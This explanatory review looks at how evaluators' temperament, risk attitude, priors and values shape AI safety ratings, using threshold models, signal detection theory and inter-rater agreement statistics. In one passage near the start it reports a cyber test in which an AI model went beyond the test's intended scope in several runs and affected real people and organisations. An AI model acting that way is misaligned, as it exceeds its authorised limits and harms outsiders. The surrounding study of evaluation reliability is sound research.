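# How evaluators' temperament and risk attitude affect AI safety judgments

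## What would it mean for temperament to shape a safety judgment?

AI safety evaluation means judging whether an AI system's behaviour is harmful, or could become so, and recording the judgment. Developers use these records to train models, decide which ones to release, and persuade outsiders that a release is safe. People make many of these judgments, and they differ in how anxious they are, how willing they are to take risks, and how convinced they already are that AI is dangerous. If these differences change the judgments, a model's safety record depends partly on who evaluated it.

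Here, an evaluator is anyone whose judgment determines whether an AI behaviour is recorded as unsafe. Evaluators do three distinct jobs.

A **rater** labels prompts or outputs, or scores their harm, but does not choose which ones to judge. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) presents a dataset of judgments about AI-generated images. Each rater read a prompt, pressed a button to reveal the image, and scored the pair on a five-point scale, once for how harmful it seemed to them personally and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. The average rater did about 55 of these tasks.

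A **red-teamer** tries to make a system misbehave and reports the results, so they have to choose what to try before there is anything to judge. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did something close to this when it tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. The institute asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

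An **auditor** weighs evidence and gives a verdict on a system's risk. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR criticised the size and framing of the survey of model use that Anthropic cited, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because other evidence suggested that the model could not do research and development in key domains. An auditor must decide what counts as evidence and how much of it is enough, rather than fill in a five-point scale.

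### Temperament, expertise and values

Temperament means lasting personal dispositions, such as anxiety, optimism or agreeableness, that exist before the task. Risk attitude is how a person weighs a possible harm against what must be given up to prevent it, not how likely they think the harm is. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence at hand. These can go together but don't have to. For example, reading many incident reports may lead a calm person to expect disaster as firmly as an anxious person who has read none.

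Differences in expertise and moral values also make evaluators disagree, in ways that can look much the same to an observer. Expertise is the ability to tell harmful from harmless. A virologist can see that a laboratory protocol would work where a layperson sees only jargon. Values determine what counts as harm, and to whom. Two equally nervous raters can disagree about a joke about religion because only one of them thinks mocking the sacred injures people. Training can supply missing expertise, and a difference in values may deserve a place in the final result. A verdict that depended on whether the evaluator was a worrier is harder to defend, although the worrier may be weighing the consequences correctly.

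Researchers sometimes list several of these causes together. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 50 posts on the social network Bluesky that carried a warning label although most annotators judged them safe. Some annotators had seen a reply without the conversation around it. Some images only resembled harmful ones, such as body art that looked like self-harm. The study also describes such judgments as "sensitive to individual thresholds and cultural background". That is plausible, but a threshold and a cultural background are different causes, and researchers cannot distinguish them from a majority vote.

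### The threshold rule

Suppose an evaluator thinks that an output is harmful with probability *p*. Flagging a harmless output costs *F*, the price of a false alarm: a useful answer blocked, perhaps, or a release delayed. Passing a harmful output costs *M*, the price of a miss. The expected cost of flagging is then (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected cost of passing is *p* × *M*. Flagging is the cheaper choice when *p* × *M* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

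*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the evaluator's threshold, which depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), an account of fairness methods at a large technology company, calls this ratio *c* and writes the threshold as 1/(1 + *c*). In its example, a doctor who considers an untreated cancer four times as bad as needless chemotherapy should treat any patient whose chance of cancer is above 20%. For a spam filter, if removing a legitimate post is ten times as bad as letting spam through, the threshold rises to 91%. Neither threshold depends on how common cancer or spam is.

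Two hypothetical evaluators agree that ten AI outputs have harm probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. One weighs a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm, and the other weighs the two equally.

| | Miss weighs nine times as much | Miss and false alarm weigh the same |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Outputs flagged | 7 | 3 |
| Expected false alarms | 3.60 | 0.65 |
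| Expected misses | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| Expected cost if a miss costs 9 and a false alarm 1 | 4.95 | 11.45 |
| Expected cost if each costs 1 | 3.75 | 1.85 |

Each evaluator's policy has the lower expected loss under their own weights. They split on four outputs out of ten, and Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.31. They agree entirely about the facts, though someone who saw only the labels might conclude that one of them was careless or badly informed. They disagree only on outputs with a probability of harm between 0.10 and 0.50. More evidence would help only by moving outputs out of that range, for instance by showing that the one at 0.30 is certainly harmless.

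A similar pattern appears in real data from language models. *aipsy-judge* (2026) had Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 check 3,000 items from conversations for signs of a person in crisis. Claude flagged 16.2%, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%, and they disagreed on 6.8% of items. If they had ranked every item identically and differed only in their thresholds for flagging, they would still have disagreed on 5.5%, the gap between the highest and lowest rates. Different thresholds could therefore account for most of the disagreement.

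The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer how someone weighs errors from the threshold they act on. If a doctor starts treating patients at a 25% chance of cancer, *Fairness On The Ground* infers that the doctor is acting as if a miss were three times as bad as a false alarm. This inference depends on knowing the probabilities, which are usually unknown for AI outputs. An evaluator who flags many outputs may simply be bad at telling harmful ones from harmless ones.

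### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, developed in the 1940s and 1950s and applied to radar operators among others, separates an evaluator's skill from their strictness. In the theory, an evaluator sums up the evidence that an output is harmful as a single number, the signal. The signals from harmful and harmless outputs form two overlapping bell curves, with the harmful outputs tending to score higher. The evaluator picks a cut-off and flags everything above it.

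*Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and it measures how well the evaluator can tell harmful from harmless. The *criterion*, *c* (a different quantity from the cost ratio above), is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the standard formulas. Let *H* be the share of harmful outputs that the evaluator flags, *FA* the share of harmless ones, and *z* the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

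*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

Imagine one evaluator who flags 93% of harmful outputs and 31% of harmless ones, and another who flags 69% and 7%. Both have a *d′* of about 2. Their criteria are about −0.5 and +0.5, so they are equally skilled and differ only in strictness. (Psychologists call the negative criterion "liberal", because the observer says yes easily. In safety work the same person is strict.)

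Plain accuracy scores don't separate an evaluator's skill from their strictness. If half the outputs are harmful, the strict and lenient evaluators are both right about 81% of the time. If nine in ten are harmful, the strict one scores 91% and the lenient one about 72%, although they are equally skilled. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of an AI model that judges whether damaged buildings are safe to enter, also notes that when most buildings in a test set are dangerous, raising the alarm more readily can increase accuracy even if the model gets no better, or gets worse, at telling dangerous buildings from safe ones.

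There is laboratory evidence that people who differ in disposition can have different criteria but nearly the same sensitivity. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which people with anxiety or low mood and a control group had to tell a high tone from a low one. Correctly identifying the high tone earned four times the reward. The groups told the tones apart about equally well, with an average sensitivity of 3.5 in the first group and 3.6 in the control group. But the first group's criterion was 0.05 and the control group's was −0.13, while the value that would have maximised reward was −0.4.

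The anxious group leaned towards the answer with the smaller reward, in a task that involved tones and no harm to anyone. It would be a stretch to conclude from this that anxious raters flag more AI outputs, since leaning towards a smaller reward is not the same as leaning towards alarm. Locke and Robinson also point out that the tones were too easy to tell apart for good measurement, because the method relies on mistakes and participants made few.

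Instructions can have a similar effect. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the formulas to language models, counting unsafe requests as signals and refusals as flags. According to its title, system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, change how readily the model refuses more than how well it distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones. If people respond to guidelines similarly, two groups of raters could differ in strictness because they read different guidelines, whatever their personalities.

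Applying the method to human evaluators raises two difficulties. First, the formulas need a right answer for every item. *Fairness On The Ground* proposes using an expert's reading of the written policy as the right answer when people label bullying posts, but the expert has a threshold too, so the formulas measure strictness only relative to that expert. Second, the model assumes that every item is either violating or benign. The same paper warns that a third, ambiguous kind will distort the estimates, and thresholds matter most for ambiguous items.

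A bigger problem is that the criterion depends on what evaluators expect as well as on how they weigh errors. An evaluator who wants to minimise expected loss will flag more readily if they consider misses worse or if they believe harmful outputs are more common. Suppose one evaluator believes that half the outputs are harmful and weighs a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm, while another believes that 90% are harmful and weighs the two errors equally. At a *d′* of 2, both should put their criterion at about −1.1, so they will flag at the same rates. We therefore can't tell from verdicts alone whether an evaluator flags readily because they fear misses more or because they expect more harmful outputs.

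### Five routes from disposition to verdict

A disposition could affect the estimate of *p*, the cost weights, the use of the rating scale, the choice of what to look for, or the prior. All five assume that the evaluator has a stable way of judging, which not every rater does. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which examines the human ratings that developers use to train language models, describes an annotator who gave 100 points for harm to a mild description of animal abuse and 6 to an explicitly graphic version, a pattern that no threshold, strict or lenient, would produce.

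An anxious evaluator may give a higher estimate of *p*, the probability that an output will hurt someone, than a calmer evaluator gives for the same output. A researcher could test this by asking evaluators for a probability before asking for a verdict. If differing estimates explain the disagreement, anxious evaluators will report higher probabilities, and the gap in verdicts will close when the researcher compares items that evaluators rated as equally probable to cause harm. Where the harm can be checked, for example by testing whether a piece of attack code runs, the researcher can also find out whose estimates were more accurate.

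If temperament affects how heavily evaluators weigh each kind of error, they can report the same probabilities and still reach different verdicts, mostly on items with intermediate probabilities. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) had two linguistics students decide whether to remove each of 500 web sentences. The students could note what harm might follow from keeping a sentence and what harm might follow from removing it. They agreed on 85% of the decisions, with a kappa of 0.46. Some disagreement remained even when both harms were considered, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much spelling them out reduced it. The students also weren't told how heavily to count each harm. A sharper test would be to tell all raters that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, then check whether the strict ones were still strict. Locke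 and Robinson suggest a complementary check for their own field, which is to measure how people value rewards in a separate lottery task and see whether the answers predict the criterion.

Temperament might affect how raters use the rating scale without affecting what they block. One rater might write 4 wherever another writes 3, for example. Their scores would then differ by a steady amount across all items, but they would rank the items the same way and block the same outputs. The wording of a question can also produce an offset, so comparisons between raters need identical wording. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of image safety ratings, 79% of annotators gave higher average scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves, and for 24% of annotators the gap was more than half a point.

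Temperament can influence what evaluators look for, which matters most for red-teamers and auditors. A researcher could let several of them explore the same system freely, log what each one tries, and then have them all judge a fixed set of transcripts. If their verdicts diverge after free exploration but converge on the fixed set, they were searching differently, and the researcher can test whether temperament predicts where each one searched. One example of what a search can find is METR's criticism that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI greatly speeds up AI research before fully automating it.

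Disagreements that look like differences in temperament may come from auditors having access to different information. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, whereas METR's later review of the same report's section on automated research drew on extensive other non-public data.

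Some evaluators have a higher prior than others, meaning that they expect more danger before they open the file. A researcher can ask for that expectation in advance and then check whether it predicts the verdict, especially where the evidence is weak, since strong evidence should bring evaluators with different priors closer together. A high prior and a biased reading of the evidence can both raise *p*, the estimated probability of harm, so the researcher needs to separate them. A higher prior multiplies the estimated odds of harm by the same factor on every item, while a biased reading may show up only on certain content, such as medical advice. Locke and Robinson propose a test for perceptual tasks that would also work here. The researcher changes the mix of items from block to block, asks participants what mix they think they saw, and checks whether that belief predicts their criterion.

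Auditors have the most room to rely on their priors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When evidence is this ambiguous, an auditor's prior could tip the verdict, though that doesn't show that one did.

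### Three meanings of risk aversion

Economists call a person risk-averse if they prefer a certain $50 to an even chance of $25 or $75. The average payoff is the same, but the person dislikes the variability. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, contrast this with signal detection theory, where risk means the likelihood of incurring a cost. An evaluator can have a low flagging threshold without being risk-averse in the economist's sense. The evaluator who flagged seven outputs in the ten-output example was minimising average cost and would have been indifferent between the $50 and the gamble.

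Economic risk aversion could still move a threshold. Lynn and colleagues argue that people who dislike variable outcomes may shift their threshold to avoid them. The direction depends on which error has the more variable outcome. If a miss is usually harmless but occasionally does great harm, a risk-averse evaluator would tend to flag more. The same evaluator would tend to let more pass if a flag usually triggers a quick check but occasionally stops a useful medical product.

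Self-reported risk tolerance is different again. It is how people describe their own willingness to take risks, usually with their own money, health or safety. When a rater misses a problem, the harm falls mainly on strangers, so a keen rock climber might still be very strict about what a chatbot tells teenagers.

In a post on an online forum for AI alignment research, one writer asked whether personal attitudes to risk explain why people disagree about the dangers of AI. The writer guessed that anxious and distrustful people would worry most and thrill-seekers least, and invited readers to report their level of concern and their everyday risk tolerance. A handful did, and no clear pattern emerged. One respondent with a high tolerance for risk was far more worried about AI than the general public is. The sample was too small to settle the matter, and the two questions would have been a poor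 test even with thousands of respondents. Concern about AI is largely an estimate of how likely disaster is, everyday risk tolerance is a self-description, and neither measures a person's threshold for flagging an output. A proper test would collect choices between gambles, a self-description, stated probabilities of harm, and verdicts on a fixed set of outputs, all from the same people.

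## How much do evaluators disagree, and how much of the disagreement lasts?

Temperament can affect a safety record only if evaluators disagree, and a lasting disposition should make them disagree in the same way from month to month. Researchers often measure disagreement by having several people judge the same items independently. They less often ask one person to judge the same item twice, which would show whether the disagreement lasts. Most of the evidence comes from raters, because it is easier to give two people the same outputs than to have two auditors repeat the same investigation.

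### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of items that two raters label the same way, but luck can make this share high. If two raters each flag 5% of outputs at random, they will agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect if each rater flagged items at random, at their own usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

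In the ten-output example, one evaluator flagged seven outputs and the other flagged three. They agreed on six outputs, three flagged and three passed, so *p*ₒ is 0.60. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Kappa is therefore 0.18 / 0.58, or 0.31. With flagging rates of 70% and 30%, even two people who rank every item identically can't reach a higher kappa, so a difference in thresholds alone can produce low agreement.

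In *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (2026), a study of safety evaluation for language models, two readers independently labelled 105 responses from the model Qwen3-Max. On one of the study's two main measures, they agreed on 80% of responses (kappa 0.29), but one reader's labels gave a rate of 24.8% and the other's gave 6.7%. Those percentages correspond to 26 and 7 responses, with 6 in common, so the readers disagreed on 21. The difference in rates alone would produce at least 19 disagreements, so different thresholds could explain nearly all of the disagreement, although the readers may instead have understood the definition differently.

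Basic kappa works for two raters and unordered labels, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to three or more raters. Krippendorff's alpha also works with missing ratings and ordered scales. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, it can count ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in numerical scores comes from differences between the items rather than between the people scoring them. Suppose one rater scores four outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The "consistency" version of the ICC ignores the steady one-point gap and equals 1. The "absolute agreement" version counts the gap as disagreement and equals about 0.77. A researcher who wants to detect whether some raters are stricter than others needs the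 absolute agreement version, or both.

### Published figures

Agreement tends to be high when trained people apply a written rule to clear cases. *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 language models, now long out of date, on 100 blatantly dangerous requests, such as how to make a bomb. Three trained annotators labelled all 3,000 responses as safe or unsafe. They were unanimous on 92%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83. The researchers had revised the guidelines over several rounds to settle edge cases, and they told the annotators to apply those guidelines rather than their own beliefs.

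Taking away context lowers agreement even among specialists. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Uni-SafeBench, a benchmark for models that both interpret and generate images. Three annotators with backgrounds in AI safety gave each response two labels, one that took the user's intent into account and one for the response alone. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.85 with the intent and 0.74 without it. For edited images judged alone, it fell to 0.63. Peng and colleagues explain that an edit can be too subtle to interpret without the request. For example, if someone asks a model to make a person look injured, the image may barely change.

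Parents who used their own judgment agreed less. For *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 parents to judge how language models respond to prompts that put children at risk. The parents called each response acceptable or unacceptable without seeing policy criteria. When a second parent re-rated the responses to 30 of the prompts, the two agreed 78% of the time (kappa 0.53).

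The parents also compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, picking the better one or calling a tie, and disagreed on 29.2% of 120 comparisons. Strictness largely cancels out in this task, because a strict parent and a lenient parent who rank responses identically should still pick the same winner. In 11.7% of comparisons, one parent picked a winner and the other called a tie, perhaps because they needed different margins before choosing. In the other 17.5% of comparisons where they disagreed, they picked opposite winners. Strictness can't explain those cases, so either the parents ranked the responses differently or at least one of them might have answered differently on another day.

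A single study can produce very different figures for different models. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had 17 trained annotators score 2,904 responses to adversarial prompts for harm on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.80 across all four models. For a follow-up, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, had 12 annotators rate four newer models on the same prompts, and reported alpha separately for each of the eight. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.94. Five of the models show why:

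| Model | Exact agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | Ratings of "not at all harmful" | Ratings of "mildly harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.94 | 81% | 4% |
| Pixtral 12B | 46% | 0.69 | 38% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.36 | 81% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64% | 0.28 | 89% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 0.28 | 73% | 14% |

Annotators gave identical scores far more often for Claude Sonnet 3.5 than for Pixtral 12B, but Claude's alpha was less than half of Pixtral's. Nearly nine in ten of Claude's ratings were "not at all harmful", so chance alone would produce little disagreement, and a few one-point differences were enough to lower alpha. Gwet's AC2, a coefficient less sensitive to such lopsided data, is higher for Claude (0.96) than for Pixtral (0.77).

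Lopsided data can't fully explain the low agreement, because GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both received the lowest rating 81% of the time, yet their alphas were 0.94 and 0.36. When annotators saw any harm in GPT-4o's responses, they usually rated it moderate or worse. More than half of the harmful ratings for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were only "mildly harmful", and the most common disagreement across the study was whether a response was mildly harmful or not harmful at all. Different groups of annotators rated the two models, so differences between the groups may also have contributed.

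In the follow-up, annotators marked 13% of their ratings of Claude Sonnet 3.5 as default refusals, compared with 63% for GPT-4o, the model they agreed on most. These counts don't fit Van Doren and Ford's earlier suggestion that agreement on Claude Sonnet 3.5 was low because it refused so often.

### Why the figures vary so much

These studies differ in their items, rules and raters, so comparing their overall figures can't show which of the three matters most. Comparisons within a study are more useful. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators applied one published safety policy to responses from nine datasets, most of them collections of attacks on language models. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.475 on one dataset to 1.0 on two others. The annotators and the policy stayed the same, so the responses probably account for most of the range.

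One of those datasets, DAN, had the same 92% unanimity as SimpleSafetyTests but a kappa of 0.53 instead of 0.83. If all three annotators labelled every response, these figures imply that only about 6% of the DAN labels were in the rarer category, whereas 20% of SimpleSafetyTests responses were unsafe. Kappas from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare without knowing how common unsafe outputs were in each.

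Borderline items also lower agreement, especially when raters can choose a middle label. In *RedVox* (2026), pairs of native speakers labelled 250 outputs from speech models in five languages as safe, controversial or unsafe. Agreement was 0.65 on Gwet's AC1, another coefficient suited to lopsided data, and rose to 0.78 when the researchers merged "controversial" with "unsafe". In French it rose from 0.66 to 0.96, so the two French speakers almost always agreed on whether an output was safe and disagreed mainly about whether the others were controversial or unsafe. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic models, had a kappa of 0.60 with three labels and 0.71 with two. Different thresholds would produce this pattern, although merging labels removes some disagreements whatever their cause.

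*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) made a more direct comparison, in which two professionals judged the actions of AI agents that operate phones. The 95% confidence interval for their agreement (kappa) was 0.69 to 0.87 on 158 representative cases and 0.57 to 0.91 on 40 borderline ones. The samples were too small to show whether the two agreed more or less on the borderline cases.

Written rules probably raise agreement too, partly by replacing each rater's threshold with that of whoever wrote the rules. Vidgen and colleagues call this the "prescriptive paradigm". The high kappa in SimpleSafetyTests therefore doesn't show that its annotators would draw the line in the same place without the rules. With written rules, temperament may matter less among the raters and more among the few people who write the guidelines. The parents in CAREBench had no such rules, but they also judged subtler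 cases and were not trained annotators. A clean test would randomly assign raters to judge the same responses with or without a policy.

Training can also reduce disagreement. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed a developer of a mental health benchmark who had put expert annotators through training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of annotation to get acceptable agreement. Discussion may correct mistakes, but it may also lead a cautious expert to adopt the group's threshold, and you can't tell which happened from a higher kappa afterwards.

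Benchmark developers also leave out items that raters can't agree on. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks in which 94% disclosed uncertainty about their labels, and many handled it by excluding borderline cases that fell below a minimum level of agreement. Agreement on the remaining items will be higher than agreement on everything the raters saw. The excluded items are also the ones where a difference in strictness is most likely to change the verdict.

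Differences in strictness matter most when only one person labels each item. For SalamahBench, two safety experts both labelled a sample of 500 prompts, then split the other 10,254 between them. If one expert was stricter, whether a prompt counts as harmful may depend on which expert labelled it.

### Separating lasting disagreement from noise

An agreement coefficient shows how much raters differ, but not whether they would differ in the same way again. To find that out, a researcher can split the variance of the scores into four parts:

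Total variance = item + rater + rater-by-item + residual

- Item variance comes from some outputs being more harmful than others in the eyes of raters generally.
- Rater variance comes from some people giving higher scores than others across the board. This is strictness.
- Rater-by-item variance comes from people having lasting reactions to particular content, such as a rater who is lenient overall but always scores jokes about religion severely.
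- Residual variance is whatever changes when the same person scores the same item again, because of mood, fatigue, inattention or the lack of any settled opinion.

If each person scores each item only once, a researcher can estimate how strict each rater is but can't separate rater-by-item variance from the residual. When a usually lenient rater scores a joke about religion harshly, the score could reflect a conviction or a misclick. Having the rater score the same joke again would help distinguish the two.

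Suppose that differences between items make up half of the total variance, so the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.50. The same people then score the same items again some weeks later. If their first and second scores correlate at 0.85, lasting differences between people make up 35% of the variance and noise makes up 15%. In other words, 70% of the disagreement lasts. If the correlation is only 0.55, just 10% of it lasts. The general formula is:

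Lasting share of disagreement = (retest correlation − ICC) / (1 − ICC)

Both cases have the same ICC, so a benchmark that reported only agreement would not show the difference between them. The delay between the two ratings has to be long enough for raters to forget their first answers, or memory will make them look more stable than they are.

An evaluator's anxious or relaxed disposition would add to rater variance if it affected their ratings generally, and to rater-by-item variance if it affected only their ratings of certain content. Values, expertise and misunderstood instructions can also cause lasting differences between evaluators, so these two variances give only an upper limit on the effect of temperament.

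Ford and colleagues' data partly separate lasting disagreement from the rest. Their statistical model gave every prompt and every rater a separate baseline, and it estimated a variance of 2.32 between prompts and 0.36 between raters. Raters differed much less than prompts did, but by enough to decide borderline cases. If an average rater has an even chance of calling a response harmful, a rater one standard deviation stricter would call it harmful about 65% of the time, and a rater one standard deviation more lenient about 35%. These estimates are approximate because the model did not fully converge. Without repeat ratings, they also can't show how much of the remaining disagreement came from lasting reactions to particular content.

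### Do raters repeat themselves?

Some ratings are very unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers who train models on human feedback wrongly assume that every rating expresses a real preference. They reanalysed ratings from PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts that people scored for harmfulness from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for nearly the same thing.

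That was an extreme case. Many of the same 100 people rated three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. A person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly more harmful, but in 8% of cases people rated the other prompt as more harmful by over 15 points.

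These figures don't measure pure noise, because the researchers decided which prompts were equivalent. A rater who doesn't recognise a technical term might give a low score every time to the version that uses it. That lasting reaction to the wording would count as rater-by-item variance.

Ghafouri and colleagues also used PRISM, a dataset in which some people rated the same chatbot exchange more than once. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 such repeats and attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real opinion, and another 14 to "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant.

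We can't tell from the 44 repeats how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers included only pairs of scores that differed by at least 15 points. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers classified all of the inconsistent ratings of generic content as non-attitudes, but they define a non-attitude partly as a rating of content that gives people no plausible basis for a preference.

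In PluriHarms, inconsistent raters were also more lenient. People with above-median inconsistency scored harm about 13 points lower on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this may be an effect of the scale, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, a developer who drops inconsistent raters to improve data quality may also end up with a stricter panel.

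Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural measures explained almost none of the inconsistency, though they can't rule out small effects. They say inattention probably isn't the full explanation either, because inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

Asking people to rate the same items again is a better test of consistency than searching old data for contradictions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they rated some of the pairs again with the responses in reverse order. Every second rating was within one point of the first. This is encouraging, but the annotators were judging similarity rather than harm, and one point can matter. When different annotators disagreed in Ford and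 colleagues' study, they were also usually one point apart, so a person whose ratings stay within one point could still differ from their own earlier rating as much as from a colleague's.

Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used feedback datasets seldom include the repeated ratings needed for such tests. They suggest that even a small set of repeated items would help, and this would cost far less than rating everything twice.

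### When the task shapes the answer

Repeat ratings would not show whether evaluators interpret a criterion the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could repeat their own scores exactly and still disagree with the other. "Harmful" is open to at least as many interpretations.

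Raters' comments in the image safety study *Just a strange pic*, which analysed 5,372 of them, show how disagreements arise. Raters were told to focus on the image, but many also judged the prompt behind it, and some remarked that a prompt was racist although the picture was harmless. Some treated a distorted face as a technical flaw, while one took it as a sign of pain. Nudity often seemed to distract raters from other concerns, such as stereotypes.

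A rater who always penalises distorted faces will look reliably strict on badly generated images, though this may have little to do with their attitude to risk. If every rater does the same, agreement will rise, but the scores will partly reflect image quality. The study can't show how much different instructions would have changed the scores, because all the raters had the same ones.

The study does allow one comparison, between its questions about harm to oneself and harm to others. Its agreement score, where higher means more agreement, was 0.57 for harm to oneself and 0.66 for harm to others. These scores contradict the paper's text, which describes raters as more consistent about themselves. If the scores are right, people agree more about what would upset others than about what would upset themselves, and benchmark designers could raise reliability just by changing the question.

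### Error or pluralism?

Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers, who were divided over what low agreement means. Some saw it as a defect to fix. One called reliability "a necessary but not sufficient condition for validity". The developer of a mental health benchmark, who said that even psychiatrists struggle to agree on what counts as harm, worked hard to get annotators to agree. Others thought a benchmark should record disagreement. One argued that stereotypes differ around the world, and that an ideal benchmark would cover the whole range of perspectives instead of enforcing a single correct answer. The researchers found most of their interviewees through professional contacts, so the interviews don't show how common each view is.

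Each side may be right about a different part of the variance. Residual variance is error on either view, since a rating that the same person would reverse next week doesn't represent anyone's values. Lasting reactions to particular content are more likely to reflect real differences in values, provided that raters understood the question in the same way. A general difference in strictness is too regular to be random error, but it could come from either values or temperament. To tell which, researchers need data on the raters themselves as well as their ratings.

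## Do background, personality and values predict who calls an output unsafe?

Several research teams have collected data on raters as well as ratings. They usually record age, gender and ethnicity, sometimes politics and moral values, and only occasionally personality. Most of the raters are paid online workers. The evidence is correlational, so it can show that people with a certain trait flag more outputs as unsafe, but not that the trait is the reason.

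### Group background

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early dataset for comparing groups of raters. Its conversations come from people trying to provoke a chatbot, now long out of date, into giving unsafe replies. For the smaller of the dataset's two parts, 123 raters in the United States judged the same 350 conversations, answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 judgments of each conversation, compared with the more typical three to five.

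In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 16 of the 23 Black raters (70%) called this unsafe, compared with 9 of the 25 White raters (36%). The researchers suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black raters more sensitive to lynching. However, they picked this example to illustrate a difference, and with groups this small the 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points either way. Even in this example, raters within each group disagreed.

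Homan and colleagues looked for general patterns by fitting Bayesian multilevel models to about 101,000 ratings from 252 raters, covering both parts of the dataset. Like Ford and colleagues' model, these models give each rater and each item a separate baseline and estimate group differences on top of those baselines. Without the rater baselines, 350 ratings from one strict woman would count as 350 separate pieces of evidence that women are strict.

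Younger raters flagged more outputs as unsafe. Gender mattered mainly in combination with ethnicity. South Asian women flagged more than White raters, and East Asian women flagged less. Homan and colleagues conclude that ethnicity makes no clear difference on its own, but this depends on the model. In their model with combinations of traits, the ethnicity figures describe only raters in the baseline categories, such as men. In their simpler model without combinations, South Asian raters flagged clearly more than White raters, and East Asian raters clearly less. Neither model included the rater's country, and many raters lived in India, so some of the South Asian effect may be a difference between India and the United States.

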